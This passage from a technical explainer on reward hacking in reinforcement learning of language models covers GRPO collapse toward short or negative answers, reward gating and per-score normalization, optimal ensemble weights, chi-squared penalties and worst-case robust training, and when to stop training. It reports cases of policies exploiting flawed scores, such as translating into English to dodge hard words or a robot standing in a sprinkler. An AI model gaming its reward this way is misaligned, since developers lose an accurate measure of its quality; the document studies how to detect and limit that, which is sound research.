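The theorem covers any rule that treats the two scores alike, gives a higher reward for one success than for none, and never gives a lower reward for two than for one. Under an idealized version of GRPO, the policy ends up writing only short responses, whatever it wrote at first. In one calculation, 45% of the starting policy's responses were careful and 5% were short. Training first increased the share of careful responses, then replaced them with short ones. In another example, the policy needed about a million updates to get 99% of the way to writing only short responses, far more than any real training run uses.

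Giving correctness more weight can make careful responses score higher on average, but GRPO can still reward brevity at full strength on hard problems, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weights. With weights w_P for correctness and w_A for brevity, careful responses get a higher average reward whenever p × w_P is greater than w_A. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, p only has to exceed 0.11. But if none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and one is short, the short response gets an advantage of 2.65 standard deviations, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001.

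Experiments by Li and colleagues support this. In a variant of the task, they replaced the brevity score with a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that point. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse, so a weight that is safe for one model may fail for another.

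To fix this, they use the correctness score as a gate. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct one earns 0.5, and a short correct one earns 1. In the simplified model, training then ends with careful responses from any starting point, as long as p is above zero. On Qwen3-4B, gating kept most of the gain from correctness-only training and shortened responses by 44%, but lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points. Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did not work, giving a pass@4 of 0.219, because a long correct solution then earned no more than a wrong guess.

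Gating requires choosing which score to trust. Li and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the base model on each score alone, then choose the score that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness in every experiment, but they note that a small change does not guarantee that a score reflects what the developer wants.

### Normalizing each score before adding

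When scores have different spreads, the one with the largest spread dominates the sum. Suppose two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first score and 0.98 with the second, so a policy trained on the sum mostly learns to raise the second. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) derives this effect for GRPO and proposes dividing each score by its standard deviation across the group of responses to one prompt before adding. In the example, the sum would then have a correlation of 0.71 with each score.

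The method was tested on translation from English to Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the resulting model's translations to the base model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% with normalization.

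Normalization gives the scores equal spreads but doesn't change their correlations. In Ichihara and colleagues' general formula, a score has more influence on training when it is positively correlated with the others. If two of three normalized scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third, the sum of all three has a correlation of 0.84 with each of those two and 0.47 with the third. Normalization also doesn't remove a length bonus that the scores share. The 20 scores in the first table already have equal variances, so normalizing them would change nothing, and length would still account for 57% of the variance.

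*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) proposes nearly the same method to fix another problem with GRPO. Suppose the policy writes two responses and the developer adds two scores of 0 or 1. If one response earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better response earns 2, so the policy learns no more from satisfying both scores than from satisfying one. Normalizing each score separately doubles the advantages in the second case.

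They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on maths problems with a point for correctness and a point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, only correct answers earn the length point, which amounts to the gate that Li and colleagues use.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
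| None (base model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate improved on the base model's accuracy. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so differences of a few points may partly be luck, but GDPO was also more accurate than GRPO on most of the other maths tests. Normalization did not change which score the policy learned first. With a smaller model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps while correctness fell, though correctness recovered better with GDPO. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

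In the experiments by Li and colleagues, normalization did not prevent the collapse. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.217 with MO-GRPO, about the same as with the plain sum. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, but they calculated that in the simplified model it also ends with short responses when few responses can be both correct and short. When more responses can be both, the outcome depends on the initial policy. This may explain why the GDPO runs did better, since many correct solutions fit within a limit of 4,000 tokens but few fit within 200.

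Normalization can even increase the influence of a score that barely distinguishes the responses to a prompt. If all 16 responses to a question are about equally polite, the small differences in their politeness scores are mostly error. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation gives those errors as much influence as real differences in correctness.

The gate works only if the score that controls it is accurate. Li and colleagues could determine correctness by checking answers against a key and running programs against tests. If a reward model supplied the correctness score instead and overrated padded answers, padded wrong answers would pass the gate, and further training would make them more common.

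## Choosing the components, their weights and when to stop

A developer who averages four reward models and has room for one more component can train another model of the same kind or add a check that works differently. If the four models' errors each have variance σ² = 1 and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their averaged error, v, is 0.625. A fifth model of the same kind lowers v only to 0.60. A fifth component whose errors have the same variance but are uncorrelated with the others' lowers it to 0.44 with equal weights and to 0.385 with the best weights.

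### Another model or a different check

The sum of the four models' errors has variance 16 × 0.625 = 10. A fifth component adds its own variance, 1, plus twice its covariance with each of the four. If it is another model of the same kind, these covariance terms add 4, and v is 15/25 = 0.60. If its errors are unrelated to the others, they add nothing, and v is 11/25 = 0.44. If it is a check whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with each of the others, v is 0.52.

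The table shows how these values of v affect the quality of the best of 16 responses and the highest gain in the KL-budget toy model. It assumes that the new check's errors come from a feature of its own that is as harmful as the others.

| Components | v | Quality of the best of 16 | Highest gain in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 0.625 | 1.39 | 1.6 |
| Five models of the same kind | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.7 |
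| Unlimited models of the same kind | 0.50 | 1.44 | 2.0 |
| Four models + independent check, equal weights | 0.44 | 1.47 | 2.3 |
| Four models + independent check, best weights | 0.385 | 1.50 | 2.6 |

Adding one independent check reduces error more than adding any number of similar models. The check can be less accurate than those models. With equal weights, it helps more than a fifth similar model if its error variance is below 5. With the best weights, the limit rises to 15.

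Independent checks are hard to find, however. A language model from another company usually isn't one, since the errors of judges from different companies were almost as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same company. A program that runs the code in a response, a search for the sources it cites, or an expert who has time to verify it is a better candidate, but each covers only part of quality. Running the code shows whether it works but not whether anyone can maintain it, so averaging the result with general quality scores partly changes what the combined score measures. Where a program can verify the answer, counting the other scores only if the answer is correct may work better than averaging.

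### The weights with the smallest error

The best weights make the variance of the weighted error, v = wᵀΣw, as small as possible while adding up to one. Suppose the developer moves a little weight from one component to another. If this lowers v, the weights were not the best ones, and if it raises v, moving weight the other way would lower it. At the best weights, a small move must therefore leave v unchanged. The rate at which v changes with the weight of component j is twice the covariance between that component's error and the weighted error of the whole ensemble, so at the best weights this covariance is the same for every component. In matrix form, Σw is a constant times 1, the list of J ones, which gives

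w = Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1) and v = 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and dividing by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1 makes the weights add up to one. In the example, the independent check gets a weight of 0.385 and each of the four models gets 0.154. Each model's error then has a covariance of 0.154 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.385 with the ensemble's error, and the check's error has the same covariance with it.

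Getting the weights exactly right matters less than adding the check. Adding it with equal weights lowers v by 0.185, and switching to the best weights lowers v by another 0.055. Even with far too much weight on the check (0.6), v is 0.46.

The formula can produce negative weights. Suppose Model 1 has an error variance of 1, Model 2 has a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 4/3 and −1/3, because subtracting some of Model 2's score cancels part of the error it shares with Model 1. This lowers v from 1 to 0.8. But if the developer has overestimated the correlation and it is really 0.5, the same weights give a v of 1.33, worse than using Model 1 alone. A negative weight also rewards a policy for writing responses that Model 2 scores badly, and further training may lead it to write responses that deserve those low scores. Afrin and Shihab note that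 a developer who wants only nonnegative weights has to solve a constrained version of the problem instead.

### What the developer has to know

With five components, Σ contains 5 variances and 10 covariances. With twenty, it contains 20 variances and 190 covariances, and the developer has to estimate all 210 from a limited number of responses.

Some errors in the estimate of Σ don't change which weights are best. Adding the same number to every entry of Σ adds that number to v for any weights that sum to one. Noise in the quality labels has exactly this effect if it is unrelated to the components' errors, so the developer will overestimate v but still choose the right weights.

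For the same reason, weights cannot remove an error that every component makes to the same degree. In the example, the check doesn't make the error that the four models share, so the best weights can reduce it. Suppose all five components also overrate confident answers, and this adds an error with a variance of 0.3. Then v rises from 0.385 to 0.685, the best weights don't change, and nothing in the calculation reveals the problem.

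The components also have to be on the same scale, so that one point of quality raises each score by one point on average. Otherwise, a model that gives every response nearly the same score seems to have the smallest variance and receives nearly all the weight. Checking the scale requires responses of known quality.

A developer with few labels can reasonably start with equal weights and change them only for a component that is clearly much better, much worse or much less correlated than the rest. In the audit of five judges on maths problems, no weighting clearly beat the plain mean.

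### Tuning the weights on questions with known answers

Wang and colleagues tune the weights directly instead of estimating Σ. Their method, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP), combines several models when choosing an answer, without training any of them further. One model writes several candidate answers. Every model in the pool then scores each candidate, for instance by the probability it assigns to the text. The method sums the weighted scores and either picks the candidate with the highest total or samples one with probabilities based on the totals. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one. An algorithm adjusts them to make correct answers as likely as possible on a small set of questions with known answers.

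They also work out the best weights in theory for choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each model's gap is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If the gaps are jointly normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. This is the earlier formula, adjusted because some models separate right from wrong answers better than others. The same weights are best if the gaps follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

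The 92% accuracy limit given earlier, for models with an average gap of 1, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, comes from the general formula Φ(1/√(ρσ²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. Four such models reach 90%. Adding a fifth with independent errors and using the best weights raises accuracy to 95%, which is higher than any number of the original models could reach.

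The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. Wang and colleagues combined a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled. They tuned the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. On its own, LLaVA answered 63.4% of questions correctly when sampling its answers and 66.1% when giving its most probable answer. The combination was generally at least as accurate as the better of its two parts. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly chance on these questions, its tuned weight became negative, because its choice of an option was then evidence against that option.

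The second experiment used school-level maths problems and four small language models. Each model in turn wrote up to 200 candidate answers per problem, and all four scored them. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119 others. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly when the candidate with the highest total score is chosen.

| Model that writes the answers | No selection | Equal weights | Weights Σ⁻¹μ from estimates | Tuned weights |
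|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 43.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

Tuned weights did best or tied for best in this table. The weights calculated from estimates of Σ and μ did well in some rows, but with Gemma's answers they were no better than no selection at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that inverting Σ caused this. The estimate for Gemma's answers had a condition number of about 4,300, compared with 42 to 95 for the others. A high condition number means that some combination of the scores hardly varies, so small errors in the estimate can cause large errors in the weights. Ignoring the covariances and using only the variances gave 47.1% with Gemma's answers, which is better than using the full Σ but still below equal weights.

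Much of the gain from tuning the weights may have come from finding the strongest model. When Gemma wrote the answers, the tuned weights were 34 for Phi, by far the most accurate of the four models, 10 for Qwen3, and 3 or less for the other two. When Phi wrote the answers, the tuned weights were all between 4.7 and 8.8 and did no better than equal weights. Choosing among Phi's answers by a single model's score or the plain sum, whichever turned out best, reached 84.5%, slightly more than the tuned weights.

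These tests could measure quality reliably because every question had a known answer. Tuning against labels that contain the same errors as some components would favour those components. The tests also involved choosing among candidates from a fixed model, and weights that suit those candidates may not suit what a policy writes after thousands of training steps.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

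Better components and weights raise the correlation between the score and true quality but never make it perfect. Another approach accepts an imperfect score and limits how much the policy can exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a score that has a positive correlation r with true quality on the base policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the score has lower true quality than the base policy.

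Measure both the score and quality in standard deviations under the base policy. The score can then be split into r × quality and a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has a variance of 1 − r². Both average zero under the base policy. When the policy changes, the average of the remainder can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of π/π₀ − 1, where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the new and the base policy. The gain in score is therefore at most r × gain in quality + √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives

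gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The result requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does. It doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors, and r already accounts for shared errors.

The formula suggests subtracting a penalty of λ√χ² from the average score, where λ is the standard deviation of the score under the base policy times √(1 − r²). If an ensemble's errors are independent of quality, λ equals √v, the typical size of the averaged error. For the four models, λ is 0.79, and adding the independent check with the best weights lowers it to 0.62.

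A χ² penalty is much harsher than a KL penalty on responses that were rare under the base policy. If the policy writes a response eight times as often as before, the response counts as log 8, or 2.1, in the KL average and as 7 in the χ² average. A χ² penalty therefore stops the policy from exploiting heavy-tailed scores to gain a large reward with little KL. The policy that gained 10 points with a KL of 0.15 nats, by writing one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time, has a χ² of about 100,000.

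Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the base policy give to actions in each situation, whereas theirs compares how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but over time it took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, a penalty on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. They expect the choice of comparison to matter too for systems that use tools or hold long conversations.

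The experiments covered five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the policy controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal was short commutes and the score was average speed, which a policy could raise by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. In a pandemic simulation, the score left out the political damage from lockdowns, and in a diabetes simulation, it prioritized the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot got points for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The last task was to train a chatbot, with a small reward model as the score and a larger one as the true quality. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

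| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy in every task. Training with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every task, while the KL penalty on actions gave little or no improvement in two of them. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was small compared with the variation between training runs. The figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Choosing that strength required the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't have.

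The guarantee can also be too conservative to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy would improve both the score and true quality, yet the lower bound never rises above zero.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption but train for the worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the score on the base policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it.

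In standard deviations, any such reward is r × score + √(1 − r²) × w, where w is some quantity that is uncorrelated with the score. In the worst case, w falls as much as a change in policy of that size allows. If P is the gain in the score, the worst possible gain in true reward is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Part of the policy's movement raises the score, so only the rest, χ² − P², can work against it. The penalty is therefore smaller than Laidlaw and colleagues' for the same policy, and the guarantee is stronger whenever it is positive.

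Both formulas apply to best-of-n sampling, for which χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table shows the results for the four reward models, whose average score has a correlation of 0.78 with quality. The second column assumes independent bell-curve errors, and the other two allow any errors consistent with that correlation.

| n | Expected gain with independent errors | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst possible gain |
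|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.62 | −0.45 | −0.43 |

A correlation measured on ordinary responses guarantees an improvement only under mild selection, here up to best-of-19. The limit rises to best-of-24 with an unlimited number of similar models, and to best-of-32 with four models and the independent check. Stronger selection may well work, but the correlation alone gives no reason to expect it.

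Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five tasks. For each task, they tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. Their policies were competitive with those trained using Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the true reward and did better under the worst-case reward, as expected, since their method optimizes for it. A comparison across many possible rewards is more informative. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations, and their policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

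In the chatbot task they also trained a policy against an ensemble of reward models. That policy improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward and did worse than their robust method in the worst case. The two approaches can be combined, since an ensemble can supply the score that the robust method starts from.

One variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time. This variant shows which features the policy would be most vulnerable to, but it did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

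Both methods depend on a network that estimates how much more often the new policy does something than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, so the resulting policies still reached situations that the base policy never reaches, where neither guarantee applies. Training it longer helped, but the network may still miss rare events. Liu and colleagues also know of no principled way to choose r.

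### When to stop

No guarantee determines how long to train, so a developer also needs a held-out check, which is a measure of quality not used in the training score. The usual practice is to save versions of the policy during training, run the check on each, and keep the one that scores highest.

A check trained on the same data as the reward models peaks too late. In the toy model with four models at ρ = 0.5, true quality peaks at 8.3 nats, 1.6 points above the base policy. Suppose the check notices all the harm done by extreme responses but has learned the same undeserved bonus for length, a × s. It measures a gain of

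τ(1 + a²) − κvτ²/2

which peaks when the optimization pressure τ is 1 + a² times its best value. With a² = 0.5, the developer stops at 18.7 nats. The check reports a gain of 3.6 points, but the true gain has fallen to 1.2. With a² = 1, the developer would stop when the policy is no better than the base policy. If the check also overlooks the harm, its reading never falls at all.

In the experiments with T5 reward models, PaLM 2 detected a decline that the T5 judge trained on the same comparisons missed. But a different model can still make the same errors, as GPT-4.1 did when it rated well-argued refusals highly.

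If the check's errors have different causes from the reward models' errors, it can be too noisy to choose between two answers and still show when to stop training. The policy isn't trained against the check, so the check's errors should average close to zero over many responses. If the error on one response is typically 1 point, the error in the average over 500 responses is typically only 0.045. Experts are too slow to score every response in training, but they can rate a few hundred from each saved version of the policy.

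This works only while the check stays out of the training score. If the developer adds the independent check to the four models with its best weight of 0.385, the policy starts to exploit the check's errors too. At the new peak in the toy model, the check overrates the average response by 2 points. A developer with two independent checks can put the cheaper one in the training score and keep the other for deciding when to stop.

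The ratio of the gain in measured quality to the gain in score gives an earlier warning. If the four models' errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, quality would keep rising by 0.62 points for every point of score. In the toy model, the ratio starts at 0.62 and has halved by the time quality peaks. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n also halves the ratio at the peak if the score rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Their reinforcement learning curve doesn't, so a falling ratio is a reason to check quality more often but doesn't show exactly when to stop.

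The developer should also remeasure ρ and the average error on the current policy's responses, because both can grow a great deal during training, as in the earlier length bonus example. Weights chosen at the start may no longer be the best, and a penalty based on the original correlation may be too weak. If the shared error has grown, the developer can stop training the policy or retrain the reward models on comparisons of the new responses.

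Rare failures can be hard to see in an average over 500 responses. A policy that writes an extreme response 1% of the time would produce about five in the sample, too few to move the average much. Reading the highest-scoring responses one by one is an easy way to find them.
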